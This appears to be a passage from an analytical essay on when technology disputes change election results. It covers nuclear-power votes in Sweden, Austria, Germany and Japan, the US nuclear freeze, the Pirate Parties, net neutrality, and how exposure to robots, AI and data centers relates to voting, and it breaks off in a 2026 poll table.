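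Petersson directed the national election study, which interviewed about 2,700 people, and concluded that nuclear power was one of three issues that decided the result. The others were a state bureaucracy that many Swedes had come to distrust and a trade union proposal for union-controlled funds that would share in company profits. Even a small effect could have mattered, because the non-socialist parties won 50.7 percent of the vote, against 47.5 percent for the Social Democrats and Communists, and the two sides would have tied if about 1.6 percent of voters had switched. But the Centre Party's gains could change the government only if they came from the left. The evidence that nuclear power contributed to the defeat is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was enough to cause the defeat by itself.

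Swedes who voted against nuclear power did not get the policy they wanted. The Liberals and Conservatives had deliberately said little about it before the election, which helped the Centre Party win votes from the Social Democrats, according to Petersson's *The Government Crisis in Sweden* (1979). After the election, they refused to give way. Fälldin became prime minister, but his government started up a new reactor at Barsebäck and collapsed in October 1978 in a dispute over two more. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the Social Democratic leader, Olof Palme, proposed a referendum, which made it easier for his party to avoid the subject in that September's election. The Centre Party fell six points to 18 percent.

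In Austria, the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) hoped to repeat the Swedish opposition's success. Both the ÖVP and the governing Socialist Party (SPÖ) had supported the country's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, which by 1978 was finished but unused. That summer the ÖVP declared that questions about the plant's safety remained unsettled. According to Bayer's study of how Austria came to reject nuclear power, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, the party wanted to make the plant the central issue of the next election. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky did not want the SPÖ to bear sole responsibility for opening the plant, so he turned to a referendum.

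Polls had shown a clear majority for opening the plant, but on November 5, 1978, voters rejected it by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, according to *The year 1978*, a history on the plant's website. Parliament then unanimously passed a law against nuclear power, which kept the subject out of the 1979 campaign. In May 1979 the SPÖ won 51 percent of the vote, the best result in its history, according to *Der politische Paradigmenbruch in Österreich* (Campbell, 1998). About 2.4 million people voted for the party, over 800,000 more than had voted for the plant six months earlier, though many of them had probably stayed home in November, when turnout was only 64 percent.

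This referendum separates an issue from a candidate more clearly than any other case, but it was not purely about nuclear power. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. According to hdgö's *1974–1978*, a page by Austria's museum of contemporary history, ÖVP members then campaigned especially hard against the plant. Bayer thinks the ÖVP probably decided the result by not asking its supporters to vote yes. Many people in districts where the party was strong did not vote.

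In a survey that the anti-nuclear group PLAGE cites, by contrast, the plant's opponents were more likely than its supporters to abstain, and most of those abstainers were SPÖ supporters who did not want to go against their party. On either account, party loyalty affected even a single-issue vote.

Party loyalty also helps explain the 1979 election, in which the two large parties together won 92.9 percent of the vote. Campbell reports that the share of Austrian voters who identified with a party fell from 75 percent in 1969 to 59 percent in 1986, so a similar dispute might have lost the government more votes a decade later. The SPÖ had also accepted the referendum result, so opponents of the plant had little reason to punish the party.

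The Austrian referendum changed energy policy more than the Swedish election did. Sweden still started up new reactors after its government changed. Austria never opened the Zwentendorf plant, although its government stayed in office. Public opinion later moved back toward opening the plant, and in 1985 Kreisky's successor tried to arrange a second referendum. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 ended those plans.

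### Two elections after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused an accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Sixteen days later, voters in Baden-Württemberg elected a new state parliament. Most Germans opposed nuclear power, as Baetz (2011) reported in *German Chancellor Angela Merkel Suffers Historic Defeat*, and the parties had clear records on it. The Greens had opposed it since their founding. Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only months earlier, with strong support from the state's premier, Stefan Mappus. Four days after the accident, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium and the immediate closure of the oldest plants.

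The CDU had led the state since 1953. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2 percent, just ahead of the Social Democrats (SPD) at 23.1 percent, and the two parties had enough seats to govern together. Turnout rose by nearly 13 points to 66.2 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*.

OSW (2011), a Polish research institute, reports a survey estimate that 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former voters of its ally, the Free Democrats (FDP), chose the Greens. These 148,000 people were about 3 percent of all voters. The Greens and the SPD beat the CDU and the FDP by about 3 points, so the two sides would have been roughly level if half of these people had stayed with their old parties.

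Not all of the voters who switched to the Greens did so because of Fukushima. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Germany's Greens rose from radical fringe to ruling power* also credits anger at an unpopular railway project in Stuttgart. When protests against the project peaked in the autumn of 2010, some polls had the Greens at around 30 percent, above their eventual result. But the Greens also rose from under 5 percent to 15.4 percent in neighboring Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted on the same day and had no such dispute. AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011), the source of the 15.4 percent figure, names Fukushima as the immediate reason for the shift in both states.

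The Greens were already gaining across Germany before the Fukushima accident, so it doesn't explain their whole rise, but it probably did decide the close race in Baden-Württemberg. *Regional elections in Germany*, published by the Martens Centre, a think tank linked to the European centre-right, concludes that Mappus would have remained premier without the accident.

Merkel's government made the phase-out of nuclear power law in the summer of 2011. In the next national election, in 2013, the Greens fell to 8.4 percent and Merkel won easily. This is broadly consistent with Meguid's research on new parties, since the CDU had copied the Greens' position, but the Greens also ran a troubled campaign in which they proposed higher taxes.

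Japan held its first general election after the Fukushima accident in December 2012, 21 months later. Public opinion had turned against nuclear power slowly. In April 2011, 51 percent of Japanese people still wanted to keep nuclear power at its current level, and 41 percent wanted less or none (Penney 2012, *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion*). By November, another poll found that 70 percent wanted to eliminate nuclear power or greatly reduce it. In the summer of 2012, weekly protests outside the prime minister's residence grew to 200,000 people by the organizers' count.

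Before Japan's 2012 election, the governing Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ) had set a goal of ending nuclear power during the 2030s. Several smaller parties also promised to end it, some of them much sooner. Only the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had governed Japan for most of the previous half-century, made no such promise. Normile (2012) reported in *Japan Likely to Reembrace Nuclear Power in Wake of Elections* that LDP candidates wanted to restart the country's idle reactors. However, the party did not make nuclear power a campaign issue. It won 294 of the 480 seats, including four of the five districts in Fukushima prefecture, and soon scrapped the DPJ's goal.

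Opinions about nuclear power matched votes only weakly in an exit poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun. Fourteen percent of voters wanted to scrap nuclear power immediately, 64 percent wanted to phase it out gradually and 15 percent opposed a complete exit. In the proportional representation vote, the LDP appears to have won 16 percent of the first group, 28 percent of the second and 43 percent of the third.

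Oguma (2016), in *A New Wave Against the Rock*, describes those last three figures as shares of LDP voters, but they match the party's national result of about 28 percent only if they are the percentage of each group that voted LDP. On that reading, about three-quarters of LDP voters wanted to end nuclear power sooner or later.

Oguma, a sociologist who took part in the anti-nuclear protests, gives three reasons why nuclear power had so little effect on how people voted. The LDP avoided the issue, voters cared more about the economy and social security, and many people, especially older ones, voted according to local and family ties. Oguma thinks the last reason matters most. Local ties can explain why the LDP kept a loyal base. But they change slowly, and the party lost the 2009 election by a wide margin, so they probably don't fully explain its later recovery.

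Changes in turnout better explain the difference between those two elections. The LDP received 16.6 million proportional votes in 2012, 2.2 million fewer than in its 2009 defeat, while turnout fell from 69 to 59 percent. Oguma cites a survey in which few people had switched from the DPJ to the LDP but many former DPJ voters had stayed home. The remaining opposition split among several parties, which helped the LDP in single-member districts. In an Asahi survey described in United Nations University's *Wakeup call for Japan's politicians*, 81 percent of people attributed the LDP's victory to disappointment with the DPJ.

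Japanese voters who wanted to end nuclear power had to support an unpopular government or choose among several small parties, while German voters could turn to one established party that had opposed nuclear power for thirty years. Vote splitting was only part of the problem in Japan. In the 2014 election for governor of Tokyo, two candidates who campaigned against nuclear power won a combined 1.94 million votes, fewer than the 2.11 million won by the LDP-backed candidate, who had promised to end reliance on nuclear power eventually.

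The German election also came much sooner after the accident. An equally early vote in Japan might not have gone the same way, because in April 2011 most Japanese people had not yet turned against nuclear power.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners in western Massachusetts put the idea, which they called a nuclear freeze, on the ballot that November. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Ronald Reagan, who promised a large military buildup, won the presidency on the same day. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried in the area.

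The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly after Reagan took office and members of his administration talked about fighting a nuclear war. In June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, ten states voted on the freeze and nine approved it. It received 61.5 percent of the vote in Oregon, according to Matassa's *Oregon awaits the freeze* (1982), and 66 percent in New Jersey, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. New Jersey's measure was advisory, and Oregon's only required the governor to write to Reagan. States have no power over nuclear weapons, so voters could support the idea without accepting any immediate consequences.

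Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012) says the freeze contributed to the Democrats' large gains in the 1982 congressional elections. It may have, but unemployment was above 10 percent that autumn and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the Democrats would probably have gained seats anyway.

By 1984 the parties differed more clearly on the nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives had passed a freeze resolution, the Republican-controlled Senate had rejected one, and the Democrats had put the idea in their platform. Wittner reports that in five polls from 1983, support for the freeze averaged 72 percent and opposition 20 percent. Reagan nevertheless won 49 states and about 59 percent of the national vote, with roughly 60 percent in New Jersey.

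If 72 percent of voters still supported the freeze in 1984, more than half of Reagan's voters must have favored it. Even if all of the 41 percent who voted for someone else supported it, the other 31 points must have come from the 59 percent who voted for Reagan.

The economy was growing strongly by then, which gave voters another reason to keep Reagan, but the freeze campaign had also lost ground. Maar argues that politicians used the campaign's popularity to win elections and then weakened its proposal. Reagan had also changed the debate in 1983 by proposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down incoming missiles, which let people who feared nuclear war see him as offering a way to avoid it. Wittner adds that news coverage of the campaign fell quickly after 1983.

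The freeze movement may have affected policy even though it did not defeat Reagan. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that officials saw it as "a serious partisan political threat" that could affect the 1984 election. McFarlane led a group of officials that organized speeches against the movement around the country. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

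This resembles Arnold's account of Congress, in which politicians respond to how voters might react later. Wittner also credits the movement with much of the arms control that followed, but that is harder to establish. Other historians emphasize Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, and the main agreements came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union in 1985.

### The Pirate Parties

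Disputes over internet policy led people to form new political parties. Rick Falkvinge founded the Swedish Pirate Party in January 2006 to loosen copyright law and protect privacy online. It won 0.6 percent in that year's national election. In April 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced four men to prison for their part in running The Pirate Bay, a site that people used to share films and music without paying. Thousands of people joined the party within days, and seven weeks later it won 7.1 percent of the Swedish vote in the European Parliament election.

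The political scientists Gissur Erlingsson and Mikael Persson (2011) tested whether votes for the Pirate Party were protest votes or issue votes. They found little sign that general distrust of politicians explained the party's support. Its voters were more distinctive in the importance they gave to its issues, such as file sharing and personal privacy. Like the British Greens in 1989, the Pirates probably also gained from running in a European election, in which voters were not choosing a government.

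In the national election of September 2010, the Pirates won 0.65 percent, and their vote fell from about 226,000 to 38,000 even though turnout was far higher. Their supporters now had to think about jobs, taxes and which coalition would govern, and a party with no seats in the national parliament had little chance of reaching the 4 percent needed to enter it. The larger parties had also begun to take more care with internet questions, and the Pirate Bay verdict was no longer news. In the 2014 European election, the Pirates won 2.2 percent and lost both their seats.

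Germany's Pirate Party won 2 percent of the vote in the 2009 national election, after a dispute over a law to block websites that carried child abuse images. Critics saw the law as a first step toward wider censorship. The party won 8.9 percent in Berlin's state election in September 2011, and over the next eight months it entered three more state parliaments with between 7 and 9 percent. Its support reached as high as 13 percent in some national polls in the spring of 2012, but it won only 2.2 percent in the 2013 national election and 0.4 percent in 2017.

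Commentators mostly blamed the party itself for the fall. Its leaders quarreled in public, and for a long time it had no agreed position on major questions such as the euro crisis. Part of its support had probably never depended on internet policy. In Berlin it also campaigned for free public transport and more open government, and it appealed to people who were tired of the older parties and could leave once the Pirates no longer seemed new. The party had gained attention from large protests in early 2012 against ACTA, an international agreement on copyright and counterfeiting, but the European Parliament rejected the agreement that July.

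The party failed in 2013 even though one of its main concerns had just drawn the world's attention. In June, three months before the election, the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the United States was collecting internet and telephone data on a huge scale, including from Germans. The Pirates gained almost nothing from the revelations. Many Germans were angry about the surveillance, but by then they had little confidence in the party, and it was hard to see what a small opposition party could do about an American agency.

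### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, for example by not slowing down one video service to favor another. In 2015, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strong rules to protect it. In December 2017, after President Trump appointed a new chairman, the commission's three Republicans voted to repeal the rules and its two Democrats voted against.

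A University of Maryland survey that month found that 83 percent of registered voters opposed the repeal, including 75 percent of Republicans. The survey first gave people a short briefing and arguments from both sides, so it measured their views after they had considered the question, which many may not have done before.

Voters who looked could see a difference between the parties. In May 2018 all 49 senators in the Democratic caucus and three Republicans voted to restore the net neutrality rules. House Democrats tried to force a vote too, but they did not collect enough signatures. Only one Republican, Mike Coffman of Colorado, signed their petition, and he lost his seat in November by 11 points. Supporting net neutrality evidently did not protect him, though one defeat in a year when suburban voters were turning against Trump doesn't show that it was no help.

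The Democrats gained about 40 House seats that November. In the national exit poll, 41 percent of voters chose health care as the most important of four issues, ahead of immigration, the economy and gun policy. Net neutrality was not one of the options, so the poll could not have detected a small group of voters who based their choice on it. But Democratic candidates in close races talked far more about health care than about net neutrality, and nothing in the results suggests that it had a noticeable effect.

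The repeal was a weak basis for a campaign partly because voters had no visible harm to blame on anyone. Supporters of the rules had warned of blocked websites and extra fees, but when the repeal took effect in June 2018, most people's internet service worked as before. Providers may have held back because they feared new laws, including one that California passed that September.

Federal policy still changed later with the party in power. A Democratic majority at the FCC restored net neutrality rules in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Because elections bundle many issues together, they can change a policy that almost nobody voted on. People who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 because of health care or the pandemic helped to bring back net neutrality, whether or not they had heard of it.

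### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases, with separate rows for the ballot measures and the elections that followed them.

| Case | Visible event | Party difference | Main rival issues | Type of vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1976 | No accident; a party leader's press conference | Clear, but not between left and right | Bureaucracy, union-controlled funds | National, proportional | Helped to change the government |
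| Austria, 1978 | A finished plant awaiting a decision | Partial; the ÖVP had recently shifted | Kreisky's future | Referendum | Voters rejected the plant |
| Austria, 1979 | The referendum, six months earlier | Small after the law against nuclear power | The government's general record | National, proportional | No sign of harm to the government |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2011 | Fukushima, two weeks earlier | Clear | Stuttgart railway project | State, proportional | Probably decided a close race |
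| Japan, 2012 | Fukushima, 21 months earlier | Real, but the LDP said little | The economy, anger at the DPJ | National, mostly single-member districts | Little |
| US freeze measures, 1982 | Arms buildup and mass protests | Not on the ballot | None on the same question | State measures with no power over weapons | Nine of ten states approved |
| US presidential election, 1984 | None close to the vote | Clear on the freeze | Economic growth | Presidential | Little, though Reagan had softened his language |
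| Swedish Pirates, 2009 | Pirate Bay verdict, seven weeks earlier | Clear | Few with high stakes | European, proportional | 7.1 percent and a seat |
| German Pirates, 2013 | Snowden's revelations, three months earlier | Unclear to many voters | The euro crisis, wages and taxes | National, proportional | Almost none |
| US net neutrality, 2018 | Repeal, eleven months earlier | Clear in Congress | Health care, Trump | Congressional, single-member districts | No sign |

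In all three elections where the issue clearly moved votes, something had brought it to people's attention within the previous two months. This fits the idea of a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public attention to a problem. In Sweden in 1976, the event was a politician's promise that his rivals could not match, so a disaster was not necessary. A recent event was also not enough by itself to move votes, as the German Pirates found in 2013.

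Disagreement between the parties was not enough to make an issue win votes, since the American parties disagreed about both the nuclear freeze and net neutrality. The successful parties also let voters act on the issue without giving up much else. Swedish and German voters could switch to the Centre Party or the Greens and still hope to be on the winning side, and Swedes who voted for the Pirate Party in the 2009 European Parliament election were not choosing a government. But American voters who wanted the freeze in 1984 had to accept Walter Mondale as president.

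These comparisons can suggest explanations but cannot test them. Even if each of the four features in the table were simply present or absent, there would be sixteen possible combinations, more than the number of cases. The entries also involve judgment by someone who already knows the results and can easily call a party difference "clear" after the party has won, or find a rival issue after it has lost.

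The cases are not a random sample of technology disputes either. Most are well known because the result was dramatic or puzzling, and several concern nuclear power, which has an unusual history of accidents and links to weapons. A fair sample would include the many elections in which parties disagreed about a technology and hardly anyone noticed, as well as more local disputes like the one over wind turbines in Ontario. The share of cases in the table where an issue moved votes therefore can't be used to estimate how often technology affects elections.

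## Votes changed by automation without blame for technology

Parties and protesters argued about nuclear power and the internet, but industrial robots seem to have changed votes in the United States and Western Europe with hardly any argument about robots. In 2016 Donald Trump promised to bring back factory and mining jobs but barely mentioned technology. Hillary Clinton's campaign website mentioned automation six times in the election cycle. When the American National Election Studies asked people that year to name the country's most important problem, three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

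Surveys about issues would therefore miss any effect of robots on the vote. Researchers have looked for such an effect by comparing places and people that robots affected to different degrees.

### Robots and the 2016 election

A direct comparison of towns with many robots and towns with few would be misleading. A struggling car plant might install robots to cut costs, while its workers turn against the government because the plant is struggling. Researchers avoid this problem by estimating a place's exposure from its mix of industries and from how quickly each industry adopts robots elsewhere. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, did this for the 722 local labor markets that make up the mainland United States:

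exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 2011) × (robots the industry added nationwide from 2011 to 2015, per 1,000 workers)

If carmakers added 20 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry added any, a place with 10 percent of its jobs in car plants would score 2, and a place with 1 percent would score 0.2.

The mix of jobs in 2011 could still reflect recent local troubles, so Frey and colleagues also used job shares from 1980. In another version of the analysis, they replaced American robot adoption with the average for ten European countries. A Michigan factory's problems in 2012 can't have changed where people worked in 1980 or how many robots European firms bought.

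Counties more exposed to robots swung further toward the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. The preferred estimate combines the 1980 job shares with American robot adoption and compares counties within the same state. Each unit of exposure added 1.3 percentage points to Trump's share of the two-party vote. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure therefore swung about 0.9 points further than one at the 25th percentile. The average county swung 5.9 points, so most of the shift had other causes.

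A small effect could still matter in an election this close. The table gives Frey and colleagues' estimates of what Trump's margin would have been, as a percentage of votes, if exposure to robots had grown more slowly. A candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win.

| | Actual result | 10% less growth | 75% less growth | 95% less growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
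| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

Clinton wins only in the last column, and only because she takes Pennsylvania by fewer than 1,000 votes out of about 6 million. In a simpler regression with the same controls, the effect of each unit is 0.5 points instead of 1.3. With that smaller effect, Clinton would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won the presidency. Frey and colleagues think the simpler estimate is probably too low.

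The effect of robots is also hard to separate from that of trade, which Trump talked about constantly. Frey and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they controlled for each area's exposure to Chinese imports and its share of jobs that were routine or could be moved abroad. But carmakers use far more robots than most industries, and car-making areas had other reasons to swing. Barack Obama campaigned in 2012 on having rescued General Motors and Chrysler, and Trump campaigned in 2016 against car plants in Mexico. The estimate based on European robot use doesn't solve this problem, because European carmakers use many robots too. With all the controls included, it is also too imprecise to be much use, at 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9.

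The evidence that areas with more new robots moved further toward Trump is fairly good. The evidence that robots decided the election is weak.

### Exposed workers in Western Europe

Automation can help one person and harm another in the same town, and a comparison of places would miss that difference. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured individuals' exposure to automation in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They use "radical right" for parties that want less open borders, oppose ethnic diversity and are often impatient with representative institutions.

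Anelli and colleagues measured each person's exposure to automation by estimating which jobs someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. They combined these estimates with scores for how easily machines could do each job and with the pace of robot adoption in the person's country that year. They did not rely on the person's current job because automation may already have changed it. A man who would once have built cars may be delivering parcels because of robots, and his current job would make him look unaffected.

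People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. Average support for those parties in the sample was only about 5 percent. In the North region of France in 2002, where exposure varied widely between people, the gap between the most and least exposed reached 6.5 points.

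These figures compare people, so they don't mean that robots produced most of the radical-right vote. Less educated men may also favor these parties for reasons unrelated to robots. The test is whether the gap in support between vulnerable and secure people widens when and where companies install robots faster. The result held after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization. Automation may cause some of those attitudes, in which case controlling for them would hide part of its effect.

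The 2021 results also show a gain for the radical left, but a significantly smaller one, even though people who lose work to machines might seem more likely to turn to parties that promise redistribution. An earlier paper, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), found that left parties gained nothing and the mainstream left may have lost votes. It suggests that promises of compensation had become less believable as governments ran short of money, and that automation had weakened the unions that once tied factory workers to the left. It also cites a psychological experiment in which people had to choose whom to lay off. They picked more immigrants when the reason was new labor-saving machinery than when it was a general restructuring.

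### Who gets the blame

Workers whose jobs might be automated seem to turn against foreigners more than against machines. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, about 2,650 people described their current jobs in enough detail for researchers to match each job with an estimate of its automation risk. Those at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, after accounting for factors including education, income, party, nationalism and local immigration. They were not clearly more opposed to companies moving jobs abroad, but 70 percent of all respondents wanted the government to discourage that.

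They might have been responding to real foreign competition, which often affects the same industries. But the pattern also appeared among workers such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, whose jobs face little threat from imports. This makes misplaced blame more plausible but doesn't prove it. The risk scores are experts' guesses about the future, and several studies have found little or no correlation between such scores and workers' own sense of risk. Other features of high-scoring jobs, such as insecurity or low status, could explain part of the result.

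Americans also recognized automation as a problem when asked about it, but they rarely raised it themselves. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 35 percent of people who were out of work but able to work said being replaced by technology was a reason, slightly more than the 32 percent who cited jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58 percent of Americans told Pew that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines.

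Foreigners are easier to blame for job losses than technology is. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that moving a factory abroad is politically potent because it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, while automation does not. A factory that moves to Mexico also makes the news, while one that replaces its welders with machines over ten years may not. Many people also like new technology. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* that most workers in Spain thought it had a positive effect on their workplace.

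Workers have blamed machines before. English textile workers smashed machinery in the Luddite risings of 1811–13, and the government sent 12,000 troops in response. But the Luddites could see which machines were doing their work, and most of them could not vote.

One American politician, Andrew Yang, did campaign on automation. He ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, warning that machines would take millions of jobs, and withdrew in February 2020 without winning a delegate. His defeat is weak evidence of how much voters care about automation, because he was a newcomer facing famous rivals and unemployment was below 4 percent.

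### Telling people about automation

Lack of information alone does not seem to explain the policies people want. In three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, making people more aware of automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that this held even when people saw evidence that automation was much the greater risk to jobs.

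In another American experiment, though, the cause of job losses did matter. People who said they had lost work to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support nationalist policies, but this difference disappeared among those who were told what had caused a job loss. Misplaced blame may be easier to correct among people who have lost a job than among the general public, although a survey can't show how long the correction lasts.

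Knowing that technology threatens jobs may not change which policies people want. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, argues from a survey experiment that Americans respond to a threat from technology by supporting measures against outsiders, which they think will protect wages and jobs at home. They regard technology as desirable, so they look for other ways to protect workers from it.

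Other experiments have found more support for government help. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column republished by Naked Capitalism, describes one in which fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effect on jobs. The information made them less worried, but it changed the policies they wanted in opposite directions depending on their earlier beliefs.

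These differences are unsurprising, since one experiment made people more afraid and another reassured them. But higher taxes, union membership and trade barriers deal with the consequences of automation, and none would give the public more say over which machines companies build or how they use them.

AI has not clearly changed this. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhang and Anil Menon in which people read forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made them slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining.

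### Exposure to AI

Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while AI can do much of the work of programmers, analysts and marketing staff. Early evidence on how exposure to AI affects voting is contradictory, partly because researchers define exposure differently.

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much demand for workers with AI skills tightened local job markets in the United States. Between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas, mostly because moderates rewarded the party in power for a better local economy. It was about 2 points in Democratic strongholds, apparently because the new jobs attracted educated workers who already leaned left.

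The effect seems too large for its cause, since one standard deviation corresponds to a rise of only about 0.1 percent in the share of vacancies that involve AI. Places where companies hire AI specialists are also unusual in many other ways, some of which may have affected the vote. But Antoniades and colleagues checked internet searches and concluded that knowledge of AI was unlikely to explain the pattern, so if the result is even partly right, AI changed votes among people who were not thinking about it.

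Workers in Western Europe in occupations more exposed to AI lean toward the mainstream right and away from both the left and the populist right, according to Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*. Lall's explanation is that these workers expect AI to raise their productivity and pay, so they see less need for redistribution. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports instead that people in more exposed occupations across 26 European countries were more likely to support the radical right, apparently because they blamed migration and had lost trust in politics.

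Timing may explain some of this disagreement. The second study uses waves 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, and most of those interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Its measure compares the tasks in each occupation with the machine capabilities described in patents, so it may record which jobs AI could affect rather than whether anyone had noticed. The more optimistic workers in Lall's study may also change their minds if AI starts to replace them.

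Feeling threatened by AI is different from having a job exposed to it. *What is Work For?* (2026), which covers four countries, shows no clear link between that feeling and a populist vote, whether people work mainly for the money or value the work itself. Using AI may change political views without causing fear. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who did felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, but became more supportive of progressive social policy.

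Maps of exposure are even weaker evidence of why people vote as they do. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. They attributed this to where office workers live and predicted that such counties might have some of the most agitated voters of the AI era. After Mayor Zohran Mamdani's side swept New York's June primary, Fortune (2026) wrote that the prediction read like a forecast of the result. But New York has expensive housing and many young left-wing voters, so the result can be explained without AI.

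Workers' fears may be starting to divide by party for reasons other than their jobs. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that until 2025 Democrats and Republicans did not reliably differ in how likely they thought they were to lose work to AI, but by early 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 points. Differences in occupation and education explained the gap in how much each party's supporters use AI, but not the gap in their fears. Party cues could be one cause.

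### Anger at the government

People can punish a government for harm without knowing what caused it. In *We Were The Robots*, workers more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. This gave them a reason to vote for somebody new, but the winner could not tell from their votes that robots had played a part. Trump responded to the decline of manufacturing with tariffs from 2018 onward and did not try to slow or direct automation.

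A policy aimed at the wrong cause may also fail the people who voted for it. PRI (2022) quotes Anelli and colleagues as saying that bringing factories home may create jobs mainly for workers whose skills complement robots. A tariff could then bring back a factory but not the jobs its former workers lost.

AI could affect elections in the same way. If it put many people out of work, the governing party would probably lose votes, and the winner could be a candidate who blamed immigrants and wanted faster AI development. Voters' anger would become pressure to govern AI only if they held officials responsible for how companies and governments use it and could vote for a candidate who offered to do something different.

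## Data centers in the elections of 2025 and 2026

People can identify a data center more easily than they can tell whether a machine replaced them at work. A data center can cover hundreds of acres, it hums day and night, and its developer usually needs permission from local officials, so neighbors know what they object to and whom to blame. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 American states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and the industry lost nearly all of them. Democrats who had campaigned against data centers won major races the same day, but Democrats won almost everywhere, so it is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed.

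### From council meetings to campaigns

By the autumn of 2026 the United States had more than 4,700 operating data centers and more than 1,500 in development, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*. Residents complained about noise, water use, lost farmland and tax breaks for companies that would create few permanent jobs. In Ohio, an independent report estimated that the tax breaks had cost the state more than $1 billion in a year. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, then paused new tax breaks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

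Higher electricity bills were voters' most common worry about data centers in a TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for, according to Lundry. Twenty-three percent named higher bills, 15 percent harm from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid, and 13 percent water use.

Data centers may not deserve all the blame for those bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that they modestly lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Each 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity reduced residential prices by about 0.4 percent, possibly because a large new customer helps pay for power lines the utility has to maintain anyway. But this estimate is an average, so bills may have risen in some places, and it doesn't cover much of the construction that people were arguing about in 2026. People whose bills rose after a data center was built nearby may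 also have blamed it, whatever the true cause.

Opponents first fought data centers in local hearings and permit decisions. Fortune (2025) described groups such as Save Prince William County, in Virginia, and reported that residents there and in Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania often kept projects out. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

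Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that no opinion there had changed so fast in the poll's 15 years, and that data centers "don't have a partisan friend." Republicans also opposed them, but less than Democrats did, and the difference seems to have grown. The table shows the share of each group that opposed a data center in their own area. The August figures come from *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by four researchers who run the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) poll.

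| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March (adults) | 75% | Not given | 63% | 12 points |
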